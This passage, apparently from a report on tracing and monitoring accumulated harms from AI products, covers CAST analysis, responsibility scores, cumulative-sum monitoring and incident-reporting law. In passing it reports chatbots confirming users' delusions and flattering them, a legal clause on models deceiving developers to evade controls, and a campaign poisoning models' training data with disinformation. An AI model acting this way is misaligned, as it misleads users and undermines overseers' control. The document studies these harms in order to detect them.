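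The analyst then has to connect each finding to a role. In the scenario with the oxygen device, the analyst can trace the doctor's mistaken belief to whoever designs the alarm screen and whoever trains the doctors. The missing link is harder to assign because it belongs to neither the data team nor the model team. The analyst has to look for someone with authority over both, such as a project leader who could have required the data team to hand over its notes. An analyst who draws the two teams in separate diagrams can easily leave that person out.

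Tracing a harm sometimes leads to a duty that no one has been given yet, rather than to a person at fault. In the storyboarding case, Rismani and colleagues noticed that the data scientists sent no feedback to the analyst who sets safety requirements for the training data. They suggest that the company may need a way to approve the data's quality.

CAST does the same job after a loss. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, the analyst records four things about each controller: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the flaws in its mental model, and the context that made its behaviour seem sensible. The slides apply this to Comair flight 5191, which in 2006 tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and nothing on the aircraft had failed. Part of the analysis, by the Comair pilot Paul Nelson,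 looks like this:

| Who | What they did or left out | What they believed |
|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Taxied to runway 26 instead of runway 22 and didn't check their compass heading against it | The airport chart showed the route correctly |
| Tower controller | Cleared the take-off without confirming where the aircraft was | It was at runway 22 |
| Airline | Left a local notice out of the crew's flight papers | The airport's broadcast would include such notices |
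| Airport | Changed a taxiway with only minimal signs | Following the regulator's guidelines was safe enough |
| Regulator's airport office | Allowed safety planning for the construction work without a pilot present | Pilots' advice was unnecessary |

The airline relied on the broadcast, but the controller left some local notices out of it. The airport relied on the regulator, whose last three inspections had found it fully compliant. An investigator who looked no further than the cockpit would have found only that the crew hadn't checked their heading. Nelson also asked why one controller was doing two jobs that night. The regulator's guidance called for two controllers, but it was only verbal, and the overtime budget was too small to cover the gap. This traces the staffing problem to a specific office, which could have put the rule in writing and checked that towers followed it.

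Barroso (2026), in *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, applied CAST to a much less serious incident at Google. Google Maps had imported census data that listed Indianapolis as "Indianapolis city (balance)", and that name appeared on the map. The error didn't start in an AI model, but several teams handled the data before it reached the public, as with many AI products. Google's ordinary investigation found two root causes. The evaluation tool couldn't detect wrong city names, and the import policy didn't tell reviewers which states to sample. Only six states had wrong names, so a reviewer who checked four states at random would have had a 59% chance of missing them all.

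With CAST, Barroso also asked why the import team had kept that policy. The team believed it would reveal any problem, which was reasonable because earlier datasets had been uniform and the team had never imported city information from the census before. He found that engineers were slow to restore the old data, partly because nobody knew how large the problem was and the division of responsibilities between them and the import team was unclear. Even with a better evaluation tool, the teams would still need to establish who decides on the next rollback.

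He adds that investigators tend to stop at a cause that is familiar, easy to fix or politically acceptable. This is a fair criticism, but analysts using CAST also have to choose where to stop. They often disagreed about the Tempe crash, so two competent people could send the same problem to different managers.

### Power, cause, blame and liability

People use "responsible" in several senses, and for a combined harm these can apply to different people. Someone may have had the power to prevent the harm, may have contributed to it, may deserve blame for it, or may have to pay for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with legal liability.

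A control structure maps who can constrain what, so it directly shows only who has the power to prevent a harm. To establish that someone contributed to the harm, an investigator needs evidence that that person's action made a difference in this case. Blame also depends on what the person knew and could reasonably have done. Liability depends on the law and on contracts, and a company may owe compensation even if none of its staff deserves blame.

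Causal contribution is, in principle, the easiest of the other three to measure. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose a product has five minor issues, each from a different team, and any three are enough to cause harm. If one team had fixed its issue, the other four would still have caused the harm. The same is true of every team, so by this test none of the five issues was a cause, and each team can excuse itself by pointing to the others.

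Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by measuring how close each contribution came to being decisive. They define its degree of responsibility as

1 ÷ (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make this contribution decisive. With five issues, someone would have to fix two others first. Three would then remain, and fixing any one of them would prevent the harm. So k is 2, and each issue scores 1/3. If exactly three issues are present, each is already decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. Their own example is an election. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority scores 1.

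*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this approach with a related legal test called NESS. Under NESS, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. All five issues pass, but the test doesn't provide a score.

The scores add up to 5/3 in the five-issue case and 3 in the three-issue case, so a court or company would have to rescale them before using them to divide a bill. Another team's carelessness can also lower the scores, which is troubling. If three issues are present and another team carelessly adds a fourth, the score for each of the original three falls from 1 to 1/2, even though nobody responsible for them has behaved any better. In a company with many careless teams, each team would get a low score.

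This is less unfair than it seems if the analyst also scores the people above those teams. A manager who could have had all five issues fixed could have prevented the harm alone, and so scores 1. The formula therefore gives analysts a reason to look further up the control structure when many small contributors each get a low score.

For the benefits assistant, a high score clearly doesn't mean blame. The harm needed the old copy, the missing link and the change in the law, so each scores 1 for the first missed deadline:

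| Who | What they could have done | Degree of responsibility | Grounds for blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Tell the office before the change took effect | 1 | None, since changing the law is its job |
| Data team | Check for changes between refreshes | 1 | Little, if the rules had seldom changed |
| Interface team | Keep the link on phones | 1 | Little, if nobody had told them the answers could be out of date |
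| Support team | Pass on the complaints | 0 | Some, for later missed deadlines |

The support team scores 0 only because the table covers the first missed deadline, which came before any complaint. For a deadline missed three weeks later, the team would score 1 if its report would have led someone to correct the answer in time. Thompson recommends describing outcomes this specifically because a vague description like "the assistant harmed claimants" makes it hard to tell who could have changed what.

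Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining blame as the degree of responsibility a person could expect given what they knew. Suppose the data team thought there was a 2% chance that its old copy would be decisive and a 6% chance that it would be one of five issues, any three of which were enough to cause the harm. Its degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 + 0.06 × 1/3 = 0.04. A team that had never considered the risk could score zero, which seems too lenient. Thompson's view of negligence suggests basing the score on what the team should have known, but people would first have to agree on what that was.

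Some evidence suggests that the degree of responsibility matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how people assigned responsibility better than either the simple test of whether the outcome would have changed or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer. But players in such a game all have the same task, while contributors in a company have different duties and amounts of power, which the score does not reflect.

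### Attributing failures among AI agents

Some AI products now consist of several agents that pass work to one another, so the problem of many hands can arise inside the software. It should be easier to solve there, because developers can log everything each agent does. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 such systems. People labelled each log with the agent responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason. When language models read the logs in early 2025, their best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Current models may do much better.

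Researchers have since tried more elaborate methods. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) presents CHIEF, which turns a log into a graph of causes before looking for the responsible step. It compares CHIEF with eight other approaches on 184 Who&When logs. One of those approaches, AgenTracer, is a small model trained on counterfactual replays, in which its developers change something in a failed run and see whether the outcome changes.

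Replaying a run is a direct way to test for causes, but changing one step at a time has the same weakness as the usual test. If five agents each make a small mistake and any three mistakes are enough for failure, correcting any single step doesn't prevent the failure. A developer would have to try correcting two or three steps together to find the combination. Each Who&When log is labeled with only one responsible agent and one step, so a program that correctly reported a joint failure would be scored as partly right at most.

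*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps several experts' views on each failure, because experts can reasonably disagree about where a run went wrong. That is more realistic than asking them to agree on one answer. But a benchmark for accumulated harms would need individual experts to name several causes of the same failure, which is different from recording their disagreements about a single cause.

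Even a perfect attribution would only identify an agent, and an agent can't be held accountable. Cooper and colleagues cite Nissenbaum's comparison of blaming a computer with blaming a bullet. An analyst may learn from the log that one agent ignored another's warning, but not who wrote the instructions that allowed this or who decided that no person needed to check. The analyst still needs the control structure to trace the agent's action to those people.

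### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that the last human in the chain tends to become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little real control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the car's operator but not Uber. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists shifting responsibility onto end users as one of nine conditions that prevent accountability for AI.

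CAST gives some protection against this, because analysts treat an operator's error as something to explain. The Comair analysis starts with the crew's mistakes, but most of its findings concern other people. PHASE gives less protection than it could. "The doctor has a wrong process model" is a neutral finding about feedback, but a hospital manager could easily read it as "the doctor didn't understand the system" and order more training. A sensible rule would be to record what information a person had, and who controlled it, before ending a trace at that person's mistaken belief.

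Leveson would keep blame out of the analysis altogether. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* argues that accident models should go beyond blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved. The MIT slides include the statement "Blame is the Enemy of Safety". People who fear punishment have a reason to hide what they know, and a combined harm is hard to reconstruct unless every contributor talks.

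Thompson thinks this can go too far. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge any individual, and argues that a report which ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for future decision makers. One of the commission's leaders later said that naming people would have split it. Leveson is probably right about the investigation itself, particularly when nobody was reckless. But if an organisation never later asks who should have acted, the same gap between two teams can remain after repeated investigations.

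### Formal and actual power

A control diagram shows who is supposed to have authority, which may differ from who has it. A safety team may have a formal right to delay a launch but never dare to exercise it. Thompson notes a related mismatch, in which the people who knew about a defect were not the ones who could change it.

The difference can be larger between companies. One of Widder and Nafus's participants built virtual reality software for Facebook's headsets. He didn't trust Facebook but depended on its hardware and store. On a diagram, his company could constrain Facebook by threatening to leave, but in practice it had little choice. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, summarises research on the risk that some AI suppliers become "too big to fail", which would make it politically difficult to hold them to account even when someone has traced a harm to them.

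After an accident, an investigator can find out what people did, as Nelson did with the verbal staffing rule. Before an accident, an analyst can ask each controller when they last used a given power and what happened next. If the safety team has never delayed a launch, or did so once and was overruled, the analyst shouldn't count its approval as a working safeguard. These questions are easy to add to STPA, although people may not answer candidly in front of their managers.

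### What suppliers don't reveal

Tracing also depends on information that other companies may not share. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used over 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They see such maps as a necessary step towards accountability, but their sources omit private deals. A map can show that one company supplies another with a model, but an analyst also needs to know what the supplier did and did not test. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which poor record-keeping makes it hard to find where the failure occurred or who can repair it.

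*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company using AI may not know about risks its suppliers created. The suppliers may keep the information confidential, they may not know about the risk themselves, or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' products and appear only in use. Disclosure rules would help with confidentiality but would do much less about risks from interaction, the typical case of accumulated harm, because no supplier has the information to disclose.

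The paper proposes keeping the company using the AI as the main responsible party, while also giving developers and integrators duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. An analyst can report a supplier's failure to provide information as a finding. If the hospital in the sepsis example can't learn which infants a supplier left out of its data, the analyst can record a missing feedback link and recommend a contract that requires the information, or tests on the hospital's own records. The hospital can also refuse to use the model for infants on whom nobody has tested it.

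For gaps that belong to no existing role, Thompson proposes naming people in advance to monitor how the organisation is structured and to change it or recommend changes. They need to be independent enough that nobody can easily pressure them, and they need to know the organisation well. These aims conflict because the people who know a team best are often friends with its members. He admits that his solution to the problem of many hands adds more hands, though with clearer duties. In the benefits office, one named official could be responsible for getting every change in the law into the stored copy before the change takes effect. That official would need the authority to order a refresh and a way to hear from the legislature and the complaints desk.

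## Monitoring for harms that build up after release

Every safety requirement from an STPA depends on assumptions about the product and the people around it. In the benefits office, refreshing the stored rules every four weeks is adequate only while the law seldom changes. If nobody checks that assumption after release, the analysis can become wrong without anyone making a new mistake.

### Turning assumptions into checks

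Leveson and Thomas recommend monitoring the assumptions directly. They use "leading indicator" for a sign that an assumption is weakening or no longer holds, because the sign should appear before the loss. The idea comes from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s. Many companies instead rely on general indicators such as maintenance backlogs, minor incidents or staff surveys. Leveson and Thomas say these have not been particularly effective, partly because factors common to many companies may not be the ones that matter most for a given product.

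The main example is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Its designers assumed that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots, so two of them can approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed there would be no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, and expected that limit to hold for 20 years. Faster aircraft or denser traffic would undermine many of the calculations in the design, even if every part of TCAS still met its specification.

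Other assumptions concerned people. When TCAS and an air traffic controller give conflicting instructions, the pilot should follow TCAS. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after several such assumptions had failed. The ground control centre was supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had not kept to this at night. Airlines were supposed to train their pilots to follow TCAS, but one of the airlines involved had not done so for a long time. Either lapse could have shown, well before the collision, that the safeguards were weakening, but apparently nobody had the job of checking, or whoever had it wasn't doing it.

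For each indicator, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. Someone also has to be responsible for checking and for acting on the result. A plan for the benefits assistant might begin like this:

| Assumption | Check | Owner | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law seldom changes between refreshes | Compare new legislation with the stored copy every week | The official responsible for the stored rules | Refresh the copy before the change takes effect |
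| Claimants can check an answer against the official page | Measure how many answers about deadlines include a link, separately for phones and computers | Interface team | Restore the link |
| Complaints filed as "user error" really are | Reread 50 of them a month, chosen at random | A reviewer outside the support team | Correct the answer and contact the claimants |
| The assistant states the stored rules accurately | Repeat the accuracy test after every model update | Model team | Go back to the previous model |

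The team should agree in advance how to respond to warnings. People tend to explain away a warning that conflicts with their other goals, and Leveson and Thomas think having a plan makes this harder. They also suggest having people outside the project do some of the checks. They mention what appears to be the Moerdijk case, in which the company had already had two explosions involving the same catalyst at its plants. Its engineers still treated the catalyst as harmless when they designed the new plant.

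An STPA can produce many assumptions, but few of them need constant attention. Good design can enforce some. For example, if the software can't display a deadline without a link, nobody has to count missing links. Others need a check only after a particular event, which Leveson and Thomas call a signpost, such as the model update in the last row of the table. Leveson wrote the TCAS specification that records these assumptions by herself, in her spare time, over a few months. That makes the work look manageable, although she already knew the system from helping to certify it.

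### When to redo the analysis

Rismani and colleagues tell PHASE users to update the analysis as the product changes, especially if the control structure changes. For example, if the benefits office let the assistant submit claims as well as answer questions, the diagram would gain a control action that could be unsafe in several new ways.

PHASE calls for reviewing the analysis again when there is a new version of the model, even if every arrow in the diagram stays the same, because retraining, updates and wider use can all outpace the safeguards. The analyst records each change in the part of the diagram it affects. For example, a change in the sepsis model's output alters the information or instruction that reaches the doctor, and a change in how the developers evaluate the model alters their feedback.

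The insulin algorithm is a harder case because it can keep adjusting its dosing policy while a patient is using it. Nobody releases a new version, so there is no obvious moment to repeat the analysis. Someone would have to monitor the doses and decide in advance how large a change calls for a review. Rismani and colleagues don't suggest such limits or a schedule. Their guideline explains where a change belongs in the analysis, but not how to detect it.

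Leveson and Thomas also want a complete review of the safety process whenever a hazard that the engineers thought they had prevented occurs even once, whether or not it causes an accident. One outdated deadline shown without a link would require a review, even if the claimant knew the right date. This rule works for hazards that should never occur. For errors that a company tolerates at a low rate, such as false matches in face recognition, a single case means little, and the company has to find out whether the rate has risen.

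### Noticing a small, lasting rise

Suppose the benefits office normally receives 40 complaints a week about missed deadlines, with a standard deviation (the typical weekly variation) of 6. If staff investigate only when weekly complaints reach 58, three standard deviations above normal, a lasting rise from 40 to 43 will seldom trigger an investigation.

A cumulative sum, a standard tool in industrial quality control, adds up small excesses from week to week:

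Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the week's figure in standard deviations above the baseline, and S starts at 0. The analyst subtracts a small allowance, k, each week so that ordinary variation doesn't pile up. When S reaches a chosen limit, someone investigates. With k = 0.25, the first five weeks might look like this:

| Week | Complaints | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
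| 2 | 46 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 37 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 49 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 43 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

None of these weeks would attract attention by itself.

A rise of three complaints a week is half a standard deviation. With an alarm at S = 8, the cumulative sum detects this rise after about 29 weeks on average, while the single-week limit takes about 161 weeks, or just over three years. The office would receive about 87 extra complaints before the cumulative sum detected the rise, and about 483 before the single-week limit did. Both methods give a false alarm about once every 740 weeks when nothing has changed, so the comparison is fair. These figures assume that the weekly variation follows a bell curve and that one week's variation doesn't affect the next.

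The single-week limit is better for sudden problems. If weekly complaints jumped by 18, the single-week limit would raise the alarm after about two weeks on average, and the cumulative sum after a little over three. An office could use both and accept a few more false alarms. Tracking more indicators also produces more false alarms. Twenty independent indicators, each with a false alarm every 740 weeks, would together produce one about every 37 weeks. With 300 indicators, there would be one every two or three weeks, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

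Staff also have to keep the baseline fixed. If they recalculate it every few months from recent weeks, a slow rise in complaints becomes part of "normal", much as NASA's reviewers based their standard on what the previous review had accepted. Complaints also increase when more people use the assistant, so the office should count complaints per thousand users.

The calculation also depends on which complaints the office counts. If the support team files these complaints as user error and the office leaves that category out, S will stay near zero no matter how many claimants miss their deadlines.

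### Finding out who is affected

Total harm can stay steady while one group suffers a growing share of it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this from user reports. The analyst compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all users. If 40% of claimants use phones, for example, the analyst might check whether phone users send more than 50% of the reports, which would be more than 1.25 times their share of claimants.

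Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who ran an ordinary statistical test after each one would probably get a false alarm eventually. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which remain valid however often the analyst checks the data. One works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the next report will come from a phone. With a moderate bet, a report from a phone multiplies the stake by 1.2, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8.

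If phones send half of the reports or fewer, these bets make no money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An analyst who raises the alarm at 20 therefore accepts at most that risk of a false alarm over the whole test. If phones actually send 70% of the reports, the stake typically grows by about 6% per report and reaches 20 after about 50 reports. To monitor ten groups at once with the same overall risk, the analyst raises the limit to 200, which delays the alarm by only about 40 reports. In the researchers' version, the bet size changes as reports come in.

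The researchers tried the betting test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid vaccination. The test looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. The researchers ran the test after the fact and already knew which side effect to look for.

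The other trial used mortgage applications that three large American lenders had refused in 2019. No reporting system existed, so the researchers simulated one under different assumptions about who would complain. With a limit of 1.2 times a group's share, the betting test needed 403 to 638 reports on average. The groups it flagged first had in fact fared worse. Lenders had refused them 65% to 70% more often than the average applicant in the data, despite their healthy levels of debt. A more cautious limit can greatly delay an alarm. At 1.8, the test needed between 4,629 and 16,425 reports.

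The main difficulty is that some groups report harm more readily than others. If a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of users, and it reports harm at most b times as readily as the average user, its true rate of harm is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group's rate of harm is at least 40% above average. But nobody can work out b from the reports alone. Some claimants on phones, for example, may never learn that the assistant gave them the wrong date, and so not complain.

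The test also can't detect a harm that rises equally for everyone, since each group's share stays the same. A cumulative sum would detect that, so an office would benefit from using both. Both methods require someone to combine the reports. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), many reporting systems have no deliberate way to do this and seem to have had little effect beyond the individual reports.

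### Rules that consider one incident at a time

A warning raised inside a company helps outsiders only if the company has to report it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined rules for when an incident should go to a higher authority. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from older rules in fields such as public health and finance, then applied them to ten cases to see whether they would have led to escalation and on what evidence. The criteria called for escalation in five cases, a lower-level alert in two and no action in three.

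The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a clear role, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code. Harms made up of many small ones were harder to assess. Users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. An assessor looking at one image might rate its severity at 2 or 3 out of 5, below the 4 needed for escalation, but might rate all the images together at 4 or 5. Gomez and colleagues found that existing AI rules provide only for judging incidents one at a time.

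Under their own criteria, assessors rate several incidents as one if the incidents occur within a set period and share a root cause. The cause can be technical, a capability of the model, or something in the context of use. Grouping incidents this way led to escalation in the Grok case and in a case of psychological harm from chatbots.

However, Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm on the scale's quantified descriptions. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale provides no way to combine scores across categories, so the decision to escalate seems to have rested on the assessors' judgement. Grouping had solved the problem of many small incidents, but the same problem recurred across categories, where several moderate scores each fell below the limit.

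Grouping incidents by cause also requires knowing the cause. The cause was easy to identify for the Grok images, which all came from one feature. In the benefits office, the complaints would arrive marked "user error", and an assessor would have no reason to connect them. It would probably help to group incidents by outcome as well, for example by looking for an unusual number of missed deadlines in one month, even if some turned out to be unrelated.

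Ten cases are a small sample, and the people who wrote the criteria also applied them. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

### What the reporting laws cover

Gomez and colleagues compared two AI laws, as they stood in April 2026, with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms. The grouping rule is modelled on DORA.

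| Law | Applies from | What firms must report | Small related incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models; 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems in the original text | Serious incidents, including serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights law | The Act mentions effects that spread at scale but provides no method for finding a pattern |
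| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models, most of which require actual harm | No grouping; the wording refers to "a single incident" |
| DORA | 17 January 2025 | Major incidents, judged by measures such as over 100,000 clients affected or over 24 hours' disruption | Firms must combine incidents that share a root cause |

The EU date for high-risk systems in the table may have changed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so a company needs to check which date now applies to its product.

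SB 53 sets clear but very high numerical thresholds: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. A security breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. The EU Act sets no number for "serious harm to a person's health", so developers have no threshold to test for. DORA's measures are somewhere in between, and a firm can check them against its own records.

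Both AI laws mostly require companies to report only after harm has happened, so when harm builds up gradually, a company may see a safety margin shrink for months without having to tell anyone. The clearest exception is a clause in SB 53 about a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. DORA would not apply to a benefits office, but legislators could copy its grouping rule into laws that do.

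### Harms without an incident

Grouping incidents can't help when a harm doesn't occur as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for a continuing, low-severity harm across many people, with no clear beginning or end. Their main example is psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. If such a condition counts as an incident, it triggers a constant alarm that soon stops being informative, but if it doesn't count, nobody ever has to report it.

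Two AI companies have published figures on conditions of this type. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT's users show certain signs in a given week. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that the company had recently put its weekly users at 800 million, which allows a rough conversion into people:

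| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Gomez and colleagues mistakenly include suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, which covers only psychosis and mania.

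ChatGPT did not necessarily harm these people, since many would have been ill or unhappy anyway. A better measure of its contribution is how often it responds badly to them. OpenAI says that an update reduced bad responses by 65% to 80%, but doesn't say how many remained in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether they were bad.

Rare signs are difficult to measure, as OpenAI warns. Suppose 700 of every million users are in crisis. A detector finds 630 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or 999 people. If a change to the detector raises that error rate to 0.15%, the number flagged rises 31%, from 1,629 to 2,129, even though no more users are in crisis. OpenAI says its future figures may not be comparable with past ones for this kind of reason. A company that wants to detect a trend should therefore run the old and new detectors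 side by side for a while.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases included Claude confirming users' delusions about surveillance and users handing over decisions across many parts of their lives. The most common severe type, distortion of a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

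About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. A team that monitored only the overall rate could see it fall because more programmers had started using the product, even if conversations about relationships were getting worse.

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from conversations that users chose to send feedback on, and the type of user who does that may have changed. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any version of the model. In the same data, users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that monitored only satisfaction might therefore mistake a growing problem for an improvement, a risk already familiar from the GPT-4o update.

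For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance limits, which financial regulators already use. Banks, for example, track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on definitions, because "disempowerment potential" and signs of psychosis overlap but are not the same. They would then measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, and set limits after that. A company would report a sudden spike, a sustained increase, or a rate above the limit for a particular harm. A single-week limit suits sudden spikes, while a cumulative sum suits sustained increases.

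The third is essential, although Gomez and colleagues emphasize abnormal changes more. A chatbot that has harmed people at a constant rate since launch will never show such a change. Someone has to decide what rate is tolerable, and the researchers warn that if nobody else does, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

### Whether the product is the cause

A rise above a limit shows that something has changed, but not that the product caused the change. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) take this problem seriously in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, while arguing that safety work neglects harms that develop over long use. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and a reviewer would approve it. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn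 which explanations the user accepts, and the user may find it harder to consider any others.

Li and colleagues suggest investigating whether chatbot use contributes to loneliness. If a user becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing, the user may be turning to it because of the loneliness, or both. They cite a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned types of chatbot use had no significant effect on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have differed from the others to begin with. Li and colleagues also cite a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which repeated use of a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-life interactions. Other research has found that companion chatbots briefly reduce loneliness.

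A company can investigate an alarm without proof of causation, but it needs better evidence before making a large change that could take useful support away from people. Li and colleagues suggest comparing two ways of responding, or two memory settings, while keeping everything else similar. If the company randomly assigned users to the two versions and tracked those users for long enough, it could learn whether its design made a difference.

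They also propose some early signs to test, including repeated agreement without good reason, increasingly narrow recommendations, and personal information that reappears in an unrelated setting. None has been validated yet. Sharma and colleagues could not track such patterns across conversations because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Monitoring whole histories would reveal more but could harm users' privacy, so Li and colleagues want providers to keep such monitoring narrow, limit how long they store the data, and ask for users' consent.

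### Harms that no single company can see

A company cannot see some harms, however well it monitors its own product. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see its model give someone dangerous help, but not what the person does with it. The police or a hospital may see the result without knowing that a chatbot was involved. If someone asks three different companies' chatbots for reassurance, each company sees only part of the pattern.

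Pooling data would also make small changes easier to detect. Suppose four companies of similar size each have a lasting rise of 0.25 standard deviations in some sign of distress. With the settings used for the benefits office, each company alone would need about 84 weeks on average to detect it. If the companies' random variations are independent, averaging the four rates halves the standard deviation. The same rise is then 0.5 standard deviations and takes about 29 weeks on average to detect. This works only if all four companies measure the same thing, which they don't at present.

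The American system for reporting vaccine side effects, which supplied the myocarditis data, is one possible model. Two public agencies run it. Patients can submit reports, and manufacturers and health professionals must, so nobody relies on one company's records. A similar system for chatbots would need an independent measure of who uses them, because the tests by Dai and colleagues compare each group's share of reports with its share of users.

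Some harms would not appear even in complete data from every AI developer. Gomez and colleagues describe a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that published disinformation so that AI models would learn from it. A NewsGuard audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the wider campaign, which did not show up in AI companies' own data. A developer can test whether its chatbot repeats such claims, but outsiders usually have to identify the suspect websites first.
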